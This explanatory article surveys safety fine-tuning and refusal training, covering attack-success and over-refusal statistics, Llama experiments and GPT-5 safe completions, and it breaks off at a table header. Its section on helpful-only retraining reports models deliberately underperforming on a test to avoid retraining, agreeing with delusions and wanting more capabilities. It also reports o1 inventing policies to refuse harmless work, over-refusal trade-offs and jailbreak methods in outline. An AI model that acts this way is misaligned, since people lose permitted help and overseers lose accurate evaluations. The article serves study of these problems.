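# How safety fine-tuning and refusal training affect the misuse of AI models

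## What safety training is and what it is meant to prevent

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model to make its behaviour safer. Refusal training is the part that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do both, so that their models refuse to help with weapons or fraud but still answer other requests. The companies differ in how much of this training they do and in what it teaches. The usual measure of success is how often a model refuses, which is much easier to determine than whether a refusal prevented harm.

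### From raw text to an assistant

Safety fine-tuning comes late in a model's development, after pretraining, which uses most of the computing. In pretraining, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) while an algorithm adjusts its internal parameters to reduce the errors. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal of chemistry and computer security, some of it dangerous, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would.

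Instruction tuning gives it that habit. Developers collect requests, attach to each an answer they would like to see, and go on training with these pairs. The technical name is supervised fine-tuning, and the exercise is still next-token prediction, only now on answers to imitate. Safety can go into the very same batch. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a paper on over-cautious models, writes the quantity that training tries to make small as, in words:

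α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. The developer picks α, a number between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful. Under this formula, the model learns to refuse the same way it learns any other answer, by imitating examples.

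Reinforcement learning usually comes next, and it trains the model on answers that the model writes itself. In the version with human feedback, people compare several answers, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, describes two common alternatives. Direct preference optimisation drops the second model and trains the first directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Constitutional AI replaces human labels of harm with a written set of principles. The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers and trains on the revisions, and an AI then supplies the feedback for reinforcement learning. Companies mix these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both training towards the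 values in a published "constitution" and using crowd workers to choose between answers and probe the model for weaknesses.

Most developers don't disclose how much of this training concerns safety. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model family with a fully public recipe, is an exception. For the smaller reasoning model, safety prompts make up 89,642 of 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples, about 4%, and 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts in the preference stage, about 6%. Each preference pair contrasts a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, whatever the topic. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. The model's safety score still rose, from 65.8 after fine-tuning to 67.7 after the preference stage and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. The gains are small, but they suggest that the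 score depends on more than the number of safety examples.

### One request and its refusal

Parents and cat owners ask which common houseplants are toxic if eaten. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study of models that comply with everything, uses this question both alone and with a second sentence saying the asker wants to slip a toxic plant into a roommate's food.

In a refusal training set, the version with the roommate would come with a target answer, a sentence or two declining to help poison someone. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely after that request. A preference pair holds two answers to the same request, with the refusal marked as better and the list of plants as worse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety training in many languages, gets such pairs from the model itself. The model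 answers each harmful request three times, and if its answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal is marked as preferred.

The model learns to refuse based on whatever in the requests best predicts a refusal, which could be the intention to poison someone or just the word "toxic". It can learn the difference only if the training data also includes the plain version of the question, answered with an ordinary list of plants. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes the same problem with prompt length. Its safety data paired short commands beginning with "Write" or "Explain" almost only with refusals, so the researchers had another model rewrite short prompts into harmless ones of the same form and added those to the data. Without such harmless examples, the model is likely to over-refuse, which means refusing harmless requests.

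Models can refuse harmful requests without any refusal training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that some base models often did so after instruction tuning only on harmless mathematics, perhaps because their pretraining text already contained many examples of assistants refusing such requests.

### What "more" safety training can mean

Comparing how much safety training two models have had requires a measure, and the most obvious one is the number of examples. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), a set of experiments on small open models, uses 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, compared with ninety thousand for Olmo 3. Small amounts can have a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts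 safely. That result is weak evidence of how the model treats people who hide what they want.

The range of harms covered by safety training data matters as well as the number of examples. A thousand examples about fraud may do nothing to prepare a model for requests about stalking. BeaverTails, a public collection of 330,000 prompt-and-answer pairs with human labels, covers 14 categories of harm. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) switched to it after early experiments with a smaller collection generalised poorly. The range of languages also matters, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

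Training prompts also vary in difficulty. Developers can train on requests that state their purpose openly, or they can construct attacks that would fool the model and train on those, which is called adversarial training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the target model's own answers to find hard cases. Two small Llama models trained only on hostile prompts became safer but also refused more harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks restored much of the lost helpfulness, but 2 to 6 more attacks per hundred succeeded. Training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half shifted the balance between safety and helpfulness but did not remove the trade-off.

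The last sense is the kind of answer the examples train a model to give. This can be a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, or a safe completion, which gives as much help as safety allows. Two models trained on the same number of examples, with equally hard prompts covering the same harms, could still answer the houseplant question quite differently.

### Misuse, and the one step a refusal can block

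Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, separates misuse from other dangers by who has bad intent, which in misuse is the user. Nobody has bad intent in a mistake, such as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. In misalignment, the model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving its overseers a convincing answer that it "knows" to be false. The categories overlap, since a misaligned system could, for example, recruit a criminal.

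The distinction matters because refusal training is meant to stop users from getting harmful help, so it would not have saved the transmission line. Making a model follow people's wishes more faithfully does not necessarily prevent misuse, since some people want bad things. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment techniques could in principle avoid this.

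A model receives the text of a request but cannot directly observe the user's intent. Many requests are dual-use, meaning they could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national defences against biological threats, which a health official and an attacker could ask in exactly the same words.

Suppose someone wants an AI model to write a program that steals passwords from the staff of a small firm. Anyone can download, run and alter the internal parameters of an open-weight model, so this person may be able to get a copy without its refusals, and the original developer will never know. If they use a company's own service instead, the company can at least restrict its model's most dangerous abilities to vetted customers.

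Refusal training is meant to make a model decline when someone asks for help with something harmful, but the model doesn't always decline. A determined user can try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that rewording a request or breaking it into smaller parts sometimes gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests in a domain, so a user who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

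If the model complies, the program it writes may still not run, or may need skills the person lacks. A classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them, may also catch the exchange after refusal has failed. Developers increasingly rely on such layered safeguards. The person then has to get the program onto the firm's computers, past whatever protection the firm has. Training the model does not affect this step. Shah and colleagues rely here on measures such as the rapid repair of software weaknesses, for cases where an attacker already has the dangerous capability.

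### Counting refusals, and what the count leaves out

Two fractions do most of the work in this field:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ hostile test prompts

over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ harmless test prompts

Anthropic (2026) reports test results on its Transparency Hub for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. Testers gave it 61 coding requests that break the company's rules, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each ten times. It refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. If everything short of a refusal counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate is 15.7%, or about 96 of 610 runs. The older Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% and helped with 88.7%, so refusing more forbidden requests does not always mean helping with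 fewer permitted ones.

A model's failure rate on hostile prompts and its refusal rate on harmless ones are hard to interpret without knowing the tests used. *Beyond Routine Compliance* counts "controversial" answers as failures along with unsafe ones, which raises the failure rate. By that count, one of its trained models failed on 19.77% of one set of hostile prompts and 53% of another. The same model refused 9% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a common test of over-refusal.

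How well refusal training prevents misuse also depends on how many times an attacker can try. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten tries would succeed is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real tries are not independent, because some requests may fail every time and repeated attempts give the company more chances to detect the attacker. But *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found from developers' own figures that attackers using inputs designed to get past safeguards succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts.

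Even a perfectly measured refusal rate doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevented. That depends on uplift, which is how much more a model helps a misuser than the other tools available to that person. Refusing to name poisonous houseplants prevents almost no harm, because any gardening book names them. But one answer in a thousand that supplies the missing step for a weapon could matter more than the other 999 combined. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a threshold called CB-1, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the coding test above, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%, three points less than Haiku 5.5, but that difference doesn't show how much more a misuser might gain when Opus, the much more capable model, fails to refuse.

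Refusals can hide what a model could do for a misuser, so developers keep helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with every request, for research and capability tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one unaided. However, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful prompts, so a test with such a model could underestimate the danger.

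Testers may also try less hard than a real attacker. Shah and colleagues propose to make up for this by giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. There is less evidence about how safeguards perform in real use. Bengio and colleagues point to important gaps in it, partly because models change faster than researchers can study them under realistic conditions. A developer's refusal rate also does not measure what people do after a refusal. If someone is refused and then finishes the job with a different model, the first developer still counts the request as safely declined.

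## More safety training data: experiments on Llama models

Models learn to refuse from examples, so researchers can test safety training by adding more examples and seeing what changes. Much of the published work uses Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, because outside researchers can retrain them. Meta has also run this experiment.

### Two experiments from 2023

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on the second generation of Llama models, compares six versions of one model. All six were trained on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Two reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, scored each version's answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

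More safety data raised the average safety score, and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score hardly changed, perhaps because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. Meta also counted refusals of harmless requests, because an average over ordinary prompts can miss a drop in helpfulness on unusual ones. On the ordinary prompts, the refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, it rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 refusals to about 57.

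One of the 210 prompts asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and Llama 2's chat model replied with a warning about cocaine. Meta gave all six versions another harmless prompt, which asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The versions with 10% of the safety data or less wrote the jokes. The 25% version refused and then offered some milder ones, and those with 50% or more only gave advice about respectful humour. The safety score for this prompt rose from 0.18 in the 10% version to 0.91 in the 25% version. Since the prompt was harmless, some of the rise in the average safety score may be over-refusal.

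Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested much smaller amounts of safety data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They mainly used a first-generation LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. When trained without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training data, was enough to reduce harm substantially.

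Adding safety examples did not hurt the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.2 with no safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000. But the model became over-cautious on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as had happened at Meta. With 2,000 safety examples, it gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts, which include questions like where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspected the training data had too few harmless prompts of this sort.

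The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, it complied with harmful commands more often than a model trained on the same questions rewritten as commands.

### Diminishing returns

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same safety data. They again started with 20,000 general examples and added randomly selected safety examples. They tested the model on hostile prompts from SALAD-Bench that the benchmark's makers had modified to get past refusals.

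| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 50.7% | 38.7% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.1% |

Increasing the number of safety examples from 50 to 250 cut the attack success rate by 36 percentage points, or about 18 points per hundred added examples, while increasing it from 500 to 1,000 cut the rate by 1.6 points, or about 0.3 per hundred. The success rates at 500 and 1,000 examples each have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the 1.6-point gain may be even smaller.

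Spreading the refusal examples evenly over the categories of harm helped most when there were few of them. With 150 examples, the attack success rate was 20.4% when they were spread evenly and 27.4% when they were chosen at random. With 1,000 examples, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Over-refusal can keep growing after the safety gains have stopped. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on between 256 and 2,048 harmful requests, each answered with a bare refusal. With 256 the model already complied with only 2% to 3% of the plainly harmful requests in two tests, so further examples could gain three points at most. Meanwhile the share of harmless XSTest prompts that it answered fell from 48% to 32%, 24% and finally 16% as the number of safety examples doubled each time. Three models from other families also got worse, by 10 to 15 points over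 the same range. (Most of this loss did not occur when the training answers gave reasons without a refusal, a change in the kind of answer taught.)

These experiments used extremely high proportions of safety data. Even in the smallest run, safety examples were a fifth of the training data, compared with about 4% in the fine-tuning of Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model. But *DataRx* (2026), which mixed safety examples into the training of three models on school mathematics, also found that better safety generally came with more over-refusal. The size of the effect differed a lot between safety datasets.

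The near-perfect score with 256 examples also depended on easy test prompts. On four tests with harder prompts, many of them jailbreaks, Kim and Kim's model trained on 256 bare refusals still complied 25% of the time on average. Adding more examples of requests that a model already refuses will probably not fix that. The obvious alternative is to train on the prompts it still complies with.

### Training on a model's own failures

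Three researchers at the University of Michigan gave two Llama models additional safety training in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have about 8 and 3 billion parameters. Meta had already given both models safety training, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more.

The researchers took 5,000 hostile prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection in which harmful requests come wrapped in role play, hypothetical stories and the like. The model answered each prompt 64 times. Three classifiers judged every answer, and it counted as harmful if at least two of them agreed. The difficulty of a prompt is then

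harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ 64

A prompt that produced 6 harmful answers would score 9.4%. The 8B model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts, and the researchers dropped these because there was no failure to correct. They also dropped five prompts that produced harmful answers every time, since the model had written no safe answer to train on. Most of the remaining 2,388 prompts were still fairly easy. Only about 5% had a harmful rate of 80% or more, while 31% had a rate below 5%.

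For each remaining prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the training target. They kept that pairing fixed across all the training sets, so that differences in the results would come from the choice of prompts. There were five sets:

- Hard: the hardest half of the remaining prompts, which is 1,194 for the 8B model, with the hardest first.
- Random: a random half of the same prompts.
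- Control: the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, with the model's own answers.
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard prompts, alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each with an answer in which the model had helped.
- Random-Mixed: the Random prompts, alternating with the same harmless ones.

In the table below, "Base" is the model as Meta released it. The first two columns for each model use WildJailbreak's own test prompts, and the third uses plain harmless prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix.

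| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: refuses harmless, hostile-looking | 8B: refuses plain harmless | 3B: attack success | 3B: refuses harmless, hostile-looking | 3B: refuses plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
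| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on hostile prompts alone cut the 8B model's attack success rate to between 2% and 3%. It also made the model refuse about a third of plain harmless requests, up from 4.5%. The 3B model refused around half of them. Mixing in harmless prompts that looked hostile reversed much of the increase in refusals, but even the best mixed model refused plain harmless requests about three times as often as the original.

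The experiment includes a control group because any further training can change a model's behaviour. On the 8B model, Control raised refusals of hostile-looking harmless prompts by 10 points and left refusals of plain ones almost unchanged. Hard raised refusals by 61 points on the hostile-looking prompts and 27 points on the plain ones. Extra training alone therefore explains about a sixth of the increase on hostile-looking prompts and almost none of the increase on plain ones. The rest comes from the hostile prompts in the training data and the refusals paired with them.

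Training on Control, the set of ordinary harmless prompts, did not make the 8B model any safer. The model's attack success rate on ClearHarm, a test of clearly harmful prompts, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. On the 3B model, however, Control cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 11.8%, which is over two fifths of the improvement that Hard achieved. The reason is unclear, but the result means that less of Hard's improvement on the smaller model can be attributed to the hostile prompts. The researchers list only one random seed for training, so small differences between the sets could be chance.

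### The trade in numbers of prompts

Suppose the 8B model receives 1,000 hostile prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that look hostile. At the rates above, the results would be:

| Model | Harmful answers per 1,000 hostile prompts | Refusals per 1,000 harmless, hostile-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 115 | 224 |
| Hard | 21 | 838 |
| Hard-Mixed | 51 | 490 |

Compared with Base, Random-Mixed prevents 36 harmful answers and adds 76 wrongful refusals, or about two for each harmful answer prevented. Hard-Mixed prevents 64 and adds 266, or 4.2 for each. Hard prevents 94 and adds 614, or 6.5 for each. Going from Hard-Mixed to Hard prevents another 30 harmful answers but adds 348 more wrongful refusals, almost 12 for each.

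Real users don't send equal numbers of hostile and harmless requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were hostile and the other 990 plain and harmless, replacing Base with Hard would prevent about one harmful answer and add about 270 refusals. Replacing it with Hard-Mixed would prevent fewer than one harmful answer and add about 97 refusals. Whether the added refusals are justified depends on how much the harmful answer would have helped the person who asked for it.

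The mixed sets also seem to improve safety less on a different test, WildGuardMix's hostile prompts. The 8B model's attack success rate on these prompts was 3.2% before the extra training. Hard lowered it to 0.3%, but Hard-Mixed lowered it only to 2.9%, and Random-Mixed raised it to 4.4%. The mixed sets did lower the rate for the 3B model. For the 8B model, though, much of their gain on jailbreaks may be specific to WildJailbreak, the source of the training prompts.

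*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* varied how closely the added harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. When the prompts were less similar, attacks tended to succeed less often and the model tended to refuse more often. A developer can therefore adjust this trade-off by changing only the harmless prompts.

### Training refusals away

A model that refuses nothing is at the other end of the scale. Developers can get close to this by leaving out safety data, as Bianchi and colleagues did with the model that gave 44 unsafe answers out of 50. Developers who want a helpful-only model usually start with one that refuses and train it to comply, which also changes other behavior.

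*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve their general ability. The models stopped refusing, but they also tended to agree with users who described delusions. They still helped with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Some misalignment also appeared, and it generally grew as training continued. The retrained Haiku often said it wanted greater capabilities, and occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer to an ordinary question.

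Helpful-only training also made models less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something unrelated, an ordinary model almost always offered sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question.

As a control, the researchers again replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. Models trained on this data still refused most harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, so the side effects came from the compliance examples.

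The change was also shallow in some ways. After giving a harmful answer, the retrained models very often expressed regret if the user asked about it. The researchers got more consistent behaviour by writing a description of a helpful-only character and also training the models on questions about it. This reduced the misalignment and the regret, and made the models more likely to follow a system prompt requiring refusals, but they still often agreed with delusions. When the researchers also trained on synthetic documents about the character, the models more often deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test where a good score would have led to retraining.

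*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar problem in OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The model recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and the researchers think this was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training. Further training on harmless data written by people made the problem worse.

These findings suggest that safety training can change more than how often a model refuses. When a company compares its finished model with a helpful-only version to find out what refusals prevent, the two may also differ in warmth, obedience and willingness to contradict a user. But the character training results suggest that much of this depends on how developers remove the refusals, and some models had few such problems to begin with.

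### The same trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5

Commercial developers rarely publish controlled comparisons, but successive versions of a model can show a similar pattern. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 61 forbidden and 61 permitted coding requests, without the classifiers that might block a request in real use. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the forbidden requests, up from 76.6% for Sonnet 4.6, and succeeded on 91.6% of the permitted ones, down from 97.3%.

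Per 1,000 requests of each kind, that is 158 more forbidden requests refused and 58 more permitted ones left without help, or about one permitted request lost for every three forbidden ones stopped. The Michigan models trained on hostile prompts did much worse, refusing at least two more harmless but hostile-looking prompts for every harmful answer they prevented. The comparison is loose, because the permitted coding requests are real but sensitive work, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitate attacks. Anthropic also doesn't attribute the difference between its models to the amount of safety training, and a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways.

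Other results for the same pair don't fit a simple trade-off, and show that one update can make a model too permissive on one subject and too strict on another. On single requests in seven languages, without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both harmful and harmless requests. It gave harmless responses to 96.7% of harmful requests, down from 97.7%, and refused 0.59% of harmless ones, up from 0.40%. Anthropic traces the drop in harmless responses mainly to conversations about illegal drugs, where advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. The additional refusals came mostly from questions about explosives, including safety procedures and regulation.

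Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer chat product restored the trade-off without further training. Sonnet 5's rate of harmless responses rose to 99.2%, and its rate of refusing harmless requests rose to 1.54%.

A model can refuse more forbidden requests without becoming less helpful on permitted ones. In the coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both, refusing 95.2% of the forbidden requests and succeeding with 94.8% of the permitted ones. Opus 4.8 is the more capable model, which may help it tell the two kinds of request apart.

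### Small models, fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

The Llama experiments may reveal less about today's leading models, which are far larger, if the trade-off gets easier as models become more capable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation of the family, gives some evidence that it does. Its 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to be comparably safe, and it was harder to keep them from over-refusing. The Michigan results also support this, since the 3B model lost more than the 8B one.

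In Kim and Kim's experiments, the larger model didn't always do better. After training on bare refusals, the 70B Llama model answered 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 48% for the 8B model. Among Qwen models, the larger one answered 53% and the smaller one 31%. Size probably helps a model draw finer distinctions, but the model won't necessarily learn them from data that contains few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Larger models are likely to show a trade-off in the same direction, but probably not at the same rates, such as 6.5 refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

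The scoring is another weak point. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the three classifiers that selected the training prompts and answers also scored the final test. If all three miss some kind of harmful answer, the training will not correct it and the test will not count it. Bianchi and colleagues' automatic judge often rated good answers to harmless requests as harmful. They trained a second judge as a check, and the safety results held up.

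The low attack success rates also come from a fixed list of prompts. The Michigan researchers took one answer to each prompt, and nobody rewrote a prompt after a refusal. An attack success rate of 2.1% under those conditions means that the model handles known styles of jailbreak well, but a person who keeps trying and changes approach could succeed more often. Bianchi and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests and said they expected experts to find ways through.

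While developing Llama 2, Meta measured how much harder safety training made an attacker's job. It had people attack successive versions of the model and trained on what they found. For the 7B version, the average tester at first found 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a violating answer. After several rounds of attacks and retraining, the figure was 0.45, or roughly one every two hours. The UK AI Security Institute has since also measured attackers' effort in hours of work, using experts and much stronger safeguards.

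## A different kind of training: safe completions in GPT-5

Training a model on more refusal examples makes it safer, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI tried a different approach with GPT-5, released in August 2025, training it to give safe completions instead of choosing between full help and none. A safe completion offers as much help as the model's safety rules allow.

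### The fireworks question

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post published with GPT-5, gives the example of a user asking ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A refusal-trained model judges whether the request is acceptable, then either answers in full or refuses, so it risks either helping someone build a bomb or failing to help someone with a harmless purpose.

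That judgement can depend on wording alone. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the research paper behind the post, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, for the same electrical specifications in two ways. o3 answered in full and added a parts list when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the request began by asking how to light the charge from a distance.

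GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the engineering version. It explained why, pointed to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This is safer than o3's answer, but it doesn't give a licensed technician the numbers they wanted. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, GPT-5 concludes that it must "refuse politely". So the example OpenAI uses to showcase safe completions is closer to a well-explained refusal than to a partial answer.

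### Teaching the model the policy

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, a method from 2024 that OpenAI used for o1 and o3. In earlier methods, developers used written safety rules to produce training examples and then trained the model on the examples alone, so it had to work out the rules for itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly:

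1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Place the relevant part of the safety policy in front of each safety-related request, let a model reason about it and answer, and filter out the bad answers.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The reasoning still refers to the policy, so the model learns both what the rules are and how to apply them.
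4. Improve the reasoning through reinforcement learning, with a reward model that has access to the policy.

Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand, which makes it cheap to produce more of them.

OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) compares the model with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. On a difficult set of harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. The o1 model also answered slightly more of the harmless XSTest prompts, 94% compared with 92.4%. It complied with 96% of harmless requests that combined text and images, while GPT-4o complied with only 48%.

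It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the method, since o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. *STAIR* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce deliberative alignment on open models, most of them with about 8 billion parameters, using 25,000 safety prompts. The models refused plainly harmful requests more often but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. The weaker models or the lack of reinforcement learning may explain the difference from OpenAI's results, since the reproduction used only supervised fine-tuning. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked well for everyday safety but pointed out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests had been designed against models that don't reason this way.

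Reasoning about rules also produced a new kind of mistake, in which the model makes up a policy and then withholds information to comply with it. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 102,000 answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and it flagged 91 such cases, or about one in a thousand. The system card also shows o1 refusing to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be a form of cheating. Such mistakes are rare, and developers can at least clarify a written policy.

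Deliberative alignment still taught the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training keeps the reasoning about policy and changes the options.

### How safe-completion training works

In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response. If the request is harmless, it answers directly. If the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it, the model gives a safe completion, which stays general and leaves out operational detail. If it can't safely fulfil even part of the request, it declines, gives a brief reason and suggests something constructive.

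Most of the change is in reinforcement learning. Refusal training rewards the model for correctly refusing. In the new method, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline, minor ones. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer either does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for instance by offering good alternatives. The reward, r, is their product:

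r = h × s

Here is how the formula might score different answers to a dangerous request. The scores are illustrative, not OpenAI's.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Partial answer within the policy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fuller answer that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
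| Full harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Safe-completion training gives no reward for a full harmful answer, however useful it is to the person asking. It gives little reward for a bare refusal, which encourages the model to find a more helpful response that is still safe. Refusal training, by contrast, could treat a polite refusal and a thoughtful redirection as equally correct.

The table also shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, which is that a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. As a result, the answer that slightly breaks the policy gets a slightly higher reward than the best answer that follows it. Roughly, extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger proportion than it lowers safety. The policy is therefore an absolute limit only where the safety score drops to zero. How often this matters depends on how steeply the safety score falls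 for small violations.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. What the model may say now depends on whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the prompt seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For example, the model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse users who state a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if they then ask for something the policy would normally allow.

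### What changed in OpenAI's tests

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training twice. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data were the same. They also compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic, but GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, so part of its advantage may not come from safe completions.

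The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations, about two thirds of them on illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader sorted the prompts by intent and scored the answers. It rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, but only for answers judged safe.

| User's intent | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | Production: safety | Production: helpfulness |
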